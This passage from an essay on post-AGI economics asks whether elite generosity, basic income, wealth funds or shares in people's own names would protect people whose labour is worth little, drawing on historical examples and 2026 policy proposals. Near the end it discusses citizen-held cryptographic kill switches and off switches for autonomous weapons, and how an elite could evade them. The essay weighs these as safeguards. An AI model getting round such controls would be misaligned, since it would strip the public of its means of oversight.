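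Powerless people would probably fare better under human elites than under an AI with no interest in people, since most humans care at least slightly about strangers. Britain accepted large losses to end slavery and the slave trade, and the United States paid for HIV treatment for millions of Africans for two decades.

However, elites have often withheld help that was cheap. Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept the oil money while children died at many times the rate in Oman. Those rulers may have cared a little about other people, but not enough to help even at that level of wealth. The United States froze its foreign aid in 2025, although HIV treatment abroad cost Americans very little.

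For a little generosity to be enough, the elite also has to care about each group of people. The formula leaves this out because it treats everyone outside the elite as one person with one income. Sweden offered some of the world's most generous benefits while its officials sterilised women they considered unfit. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had a similar worry, that a government might halve the basic income of anyone whose politics it dislikes.

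### Does it want their land and energy?

Growth makes manufactured goods cheap, but it creates no new land on Earth. If everyone spends the same share of their income on land, people who receive 1 percent of all income can afford 1 percent of the land. One percent of the Earth's habitable land is about the area of Egypt. Eight billion people living there would be as crowded as Singapore's residents, with no room for farms. Even if the elite's gift equaled today's entire output, it could leave people short of space and food, unless machines could make food without fields.

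Economists sometimes reply that the strong gain more by trading with the weak than by robbing them. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this assumes the weaker side survives and keeps its land. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners could make on it. German settlers seized the Herero's land and cattle, and British settlers in Kenya took land from the Kikuyu, when Germany and Britain were among the richest countries in the world.

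An elite that could mine asteroids and collect sunlight in space would need the Earth less, so even a slight fondness for its inhabitants might be enough to protect them. The danger is greater while everyone still depends on the same land and power stations. Data centres already compete with households for electricity. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), argues that AI companies should cover the resulting price increases, and says Anthropic has pledged to do so.

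### Does it enjoy being above them?

Hume and Olson both thought that rich people go on competing for rank and power after they have every comfort. Suppose the elite also enjoys the gap between itself and everyone else, by an amount d log(c/p). Its total satisfaction becomes

(1 + d) log c + (0.01 − d) log p

If d is 0.01, the pleasure of superiority exactly cancels the sympathy, and the elite gives nothing. If d is larger, the elite benefits from making other people poorer and will pay something to do it. So a taste for domination that is tiny compared with the elite's love of its own comfort can eliminate the whole gift.

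Elites have sometimes paid to do harm. General von Trotha spent German money driving the Herero into the desert, although the colony's governor wanted them as workers. In 1862 the slave states that stayed in the Union turned down federal compensation for freeing their slaves, though their slaveholders may have expected slavery to remain profitable. English poor-law guardians paid extra to keep paupers in workhouses, but mainly to deter others from applying.

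The desire for status can also make people generous. Another reader of Alexander's blog recalled that rich Romans competed to pay for games and public buildings. A third suggested that nobody would have more prestige than the person who gave everyone a moon. The experiment in which millionaires gave more to powerless people is also evidence against a general pleasure in domination, though the experiment gave the millionaires no real power over anyone.

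### Competition, and the lone benefactor

A generous member of the elite might fall behind rivals who give nothing. The gap is small if they compete only by investing. Suppose two rivals start with equal wealth and each earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests all the income, and the other gives away 1 percent of it and reinvests the rest. After a century, the generous one still has 91 percent as much wealth as the other.

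Wars and races for a market are more dangerous, because a small lead can decide them. In 1943 Britain's War Cabinet kept ships for the war that could have carried grain to Bengal, and in 2025 the British government cut foreign aid to pay for defence. Anthropic (2026) says in its *Economic Policy Framework* that if only one company slows its replacement of workers, it "simply cedes the market" to the others, and that any rule requiring a slowdown must apply to all of them. Slowing down would cost a company far more than giving away 1 percent, but the same pressure would discourage any gift large enough to affect who wins.

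The rich could also enforce generosity on one another. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which owners of robots cooperate only with owners who make a yearly transfer to everyone else. Taxpayers already do something similar by funding the courts that punish tax evaders. But a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

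Perhaps one generous person would be enough. Readers of Alexander's blog pointed to Bill Gates and to the more than 230 people who have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth. How much one person can do depends on their share of the economy. If the elite had a thousand equally rich members and one of them gave away 1 percent of their wealth, the economy would need to grow 100,000-fold before the gift matched today's output, or a thousandfold if that member gave away everything.

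One hostile member of the elite could undo the generosity of others, because a benefactor who can feed people can't necessarily defend them. A reader compared ordinary people to a white rhino that one billionaire wants to protect and another wants to kill for its horn. In German South West Africa, the governor opposed exterminating the Herero, but Trotha commanded the army.

### A gift that can stop

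People who live on gifts depend on the giver's mood, and later on that of the giver's heirs. A gift with a 2 percent chance each year of ending for good lasts fifty years on average, but has only a one in five chance of lasting through an eighty-year life. In January 2025, American aid that patients relied on stopped suddenly.

OpenAI changed a promise to share its profits before that promise had paid anything. It originally capped its early investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be, because most of the gains from a very powerful AI would have gone to the public. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. The people who might have benefited from the cap had no right to keep it.

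Pensioners and disabled people receive large transfers year after year in every developed country, although few of them work. Trammell and Ho take this as evidence that support for people whose labour is worth little can last. But those recipients can vote, and nearly all of them have relatives whose work the state needs.

### Giving people a claim

Trammell and Ho order the alternatives by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the machines, companies and other assets that would produce most income. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The last column lists what would keep each arrangement in place.

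| Arrangement | What citizens would have | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The givers' consciences and pressure from their peers |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Elections, tax officials and courts |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A stake held by the government | Elections and courts, plus the fund's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Courts and police who uphold property rights |
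| Capital with kill switches | The power to shut down particular machines | Citizens themselves |

Citizens who received a basic income could buy shares with it if they wanted security. Trammell and Ho give several reasons a government might hand out capital instead. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages, and a fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Spreading ownership widely also protects everyone, because a few people who owned most of the machines could use them to dominate the rest.

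In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The plan leaves politicians and companies to work out where the money would come from, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". By July, OpenAI was discussing giving 5 percent of its shares to the US government. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary, and adds that a government with shares would have a financial interest in its decisions about restricting OpenAI's models.

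Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take half of the stock of the largest American AI companies in a one-time tax, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Paying out 5 percent of the $7 trillion fund each year would give every American just over $1,000 a year. A fund with only a 5 percent stake in each company would give them about $100 a year at the same payout rate.

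The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, seven commissioners who would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. Citizens would therefore control the companies only through politicians. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock. Wealth funds were still only proposals in October, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026).

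Anthropic prefers investment accounts in people's own names. The US government has begun to open these for newborns, and Anthropic's framework would extend them to all working-age adults and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income and wealth funds for a time of unprecedented unemployment. The company has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, but Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* points out that Anthropic had not promised any of its own shares, and asks whether the framework is a "credible commitment or cheap talk".

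### What if the enforcers no longer need the public?

A legal claim is harder to withdraw than a gift, but politicians can still withdraw it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used it as a model, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the money, because legislators had to approve it each year. Alaskans still had some leverage, because they could vote those legislators out.

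Shares in people's own names avoid that yearly decision, but they still depend on someone enforcing the owner's rights. The Cherokee had treaties guaranteeing their land in Georgia, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had no authority there. Soldiers drove most of them out six years later, and thousands died. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, calls shares "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the AIs themselves. In a discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, a commenter replied that companies will probably keep telling their AIs to obey national law, so very capable AIs might preserve existing institutions. This would help only if nobody who could change those instructions wanted to change them.

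A kill switch would restore something like the power to strike. The 2023 essay suggests giving everyone a piece of a cryptographic key that AIs would need to accept an order. Thousands or millions of people acting together could then stop the machines, but no single person could paralyse the country. Its author did not know how to build such a system. An elite could also get round it by secretly building machines without the lock, so the public would need inspectors it could trust. Trammell and Ho warn that such controls will not appear by default and may be politically possible only for a limited time.

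Amodei proposes controls on fully autonomous weapons, which could be used to overpower everyone else. He would ban their domestic use and put those used abroad under the oversight of courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. Without such controls, a court could rule that a citizen's shares had been stolen but have nobody to send to recover them.
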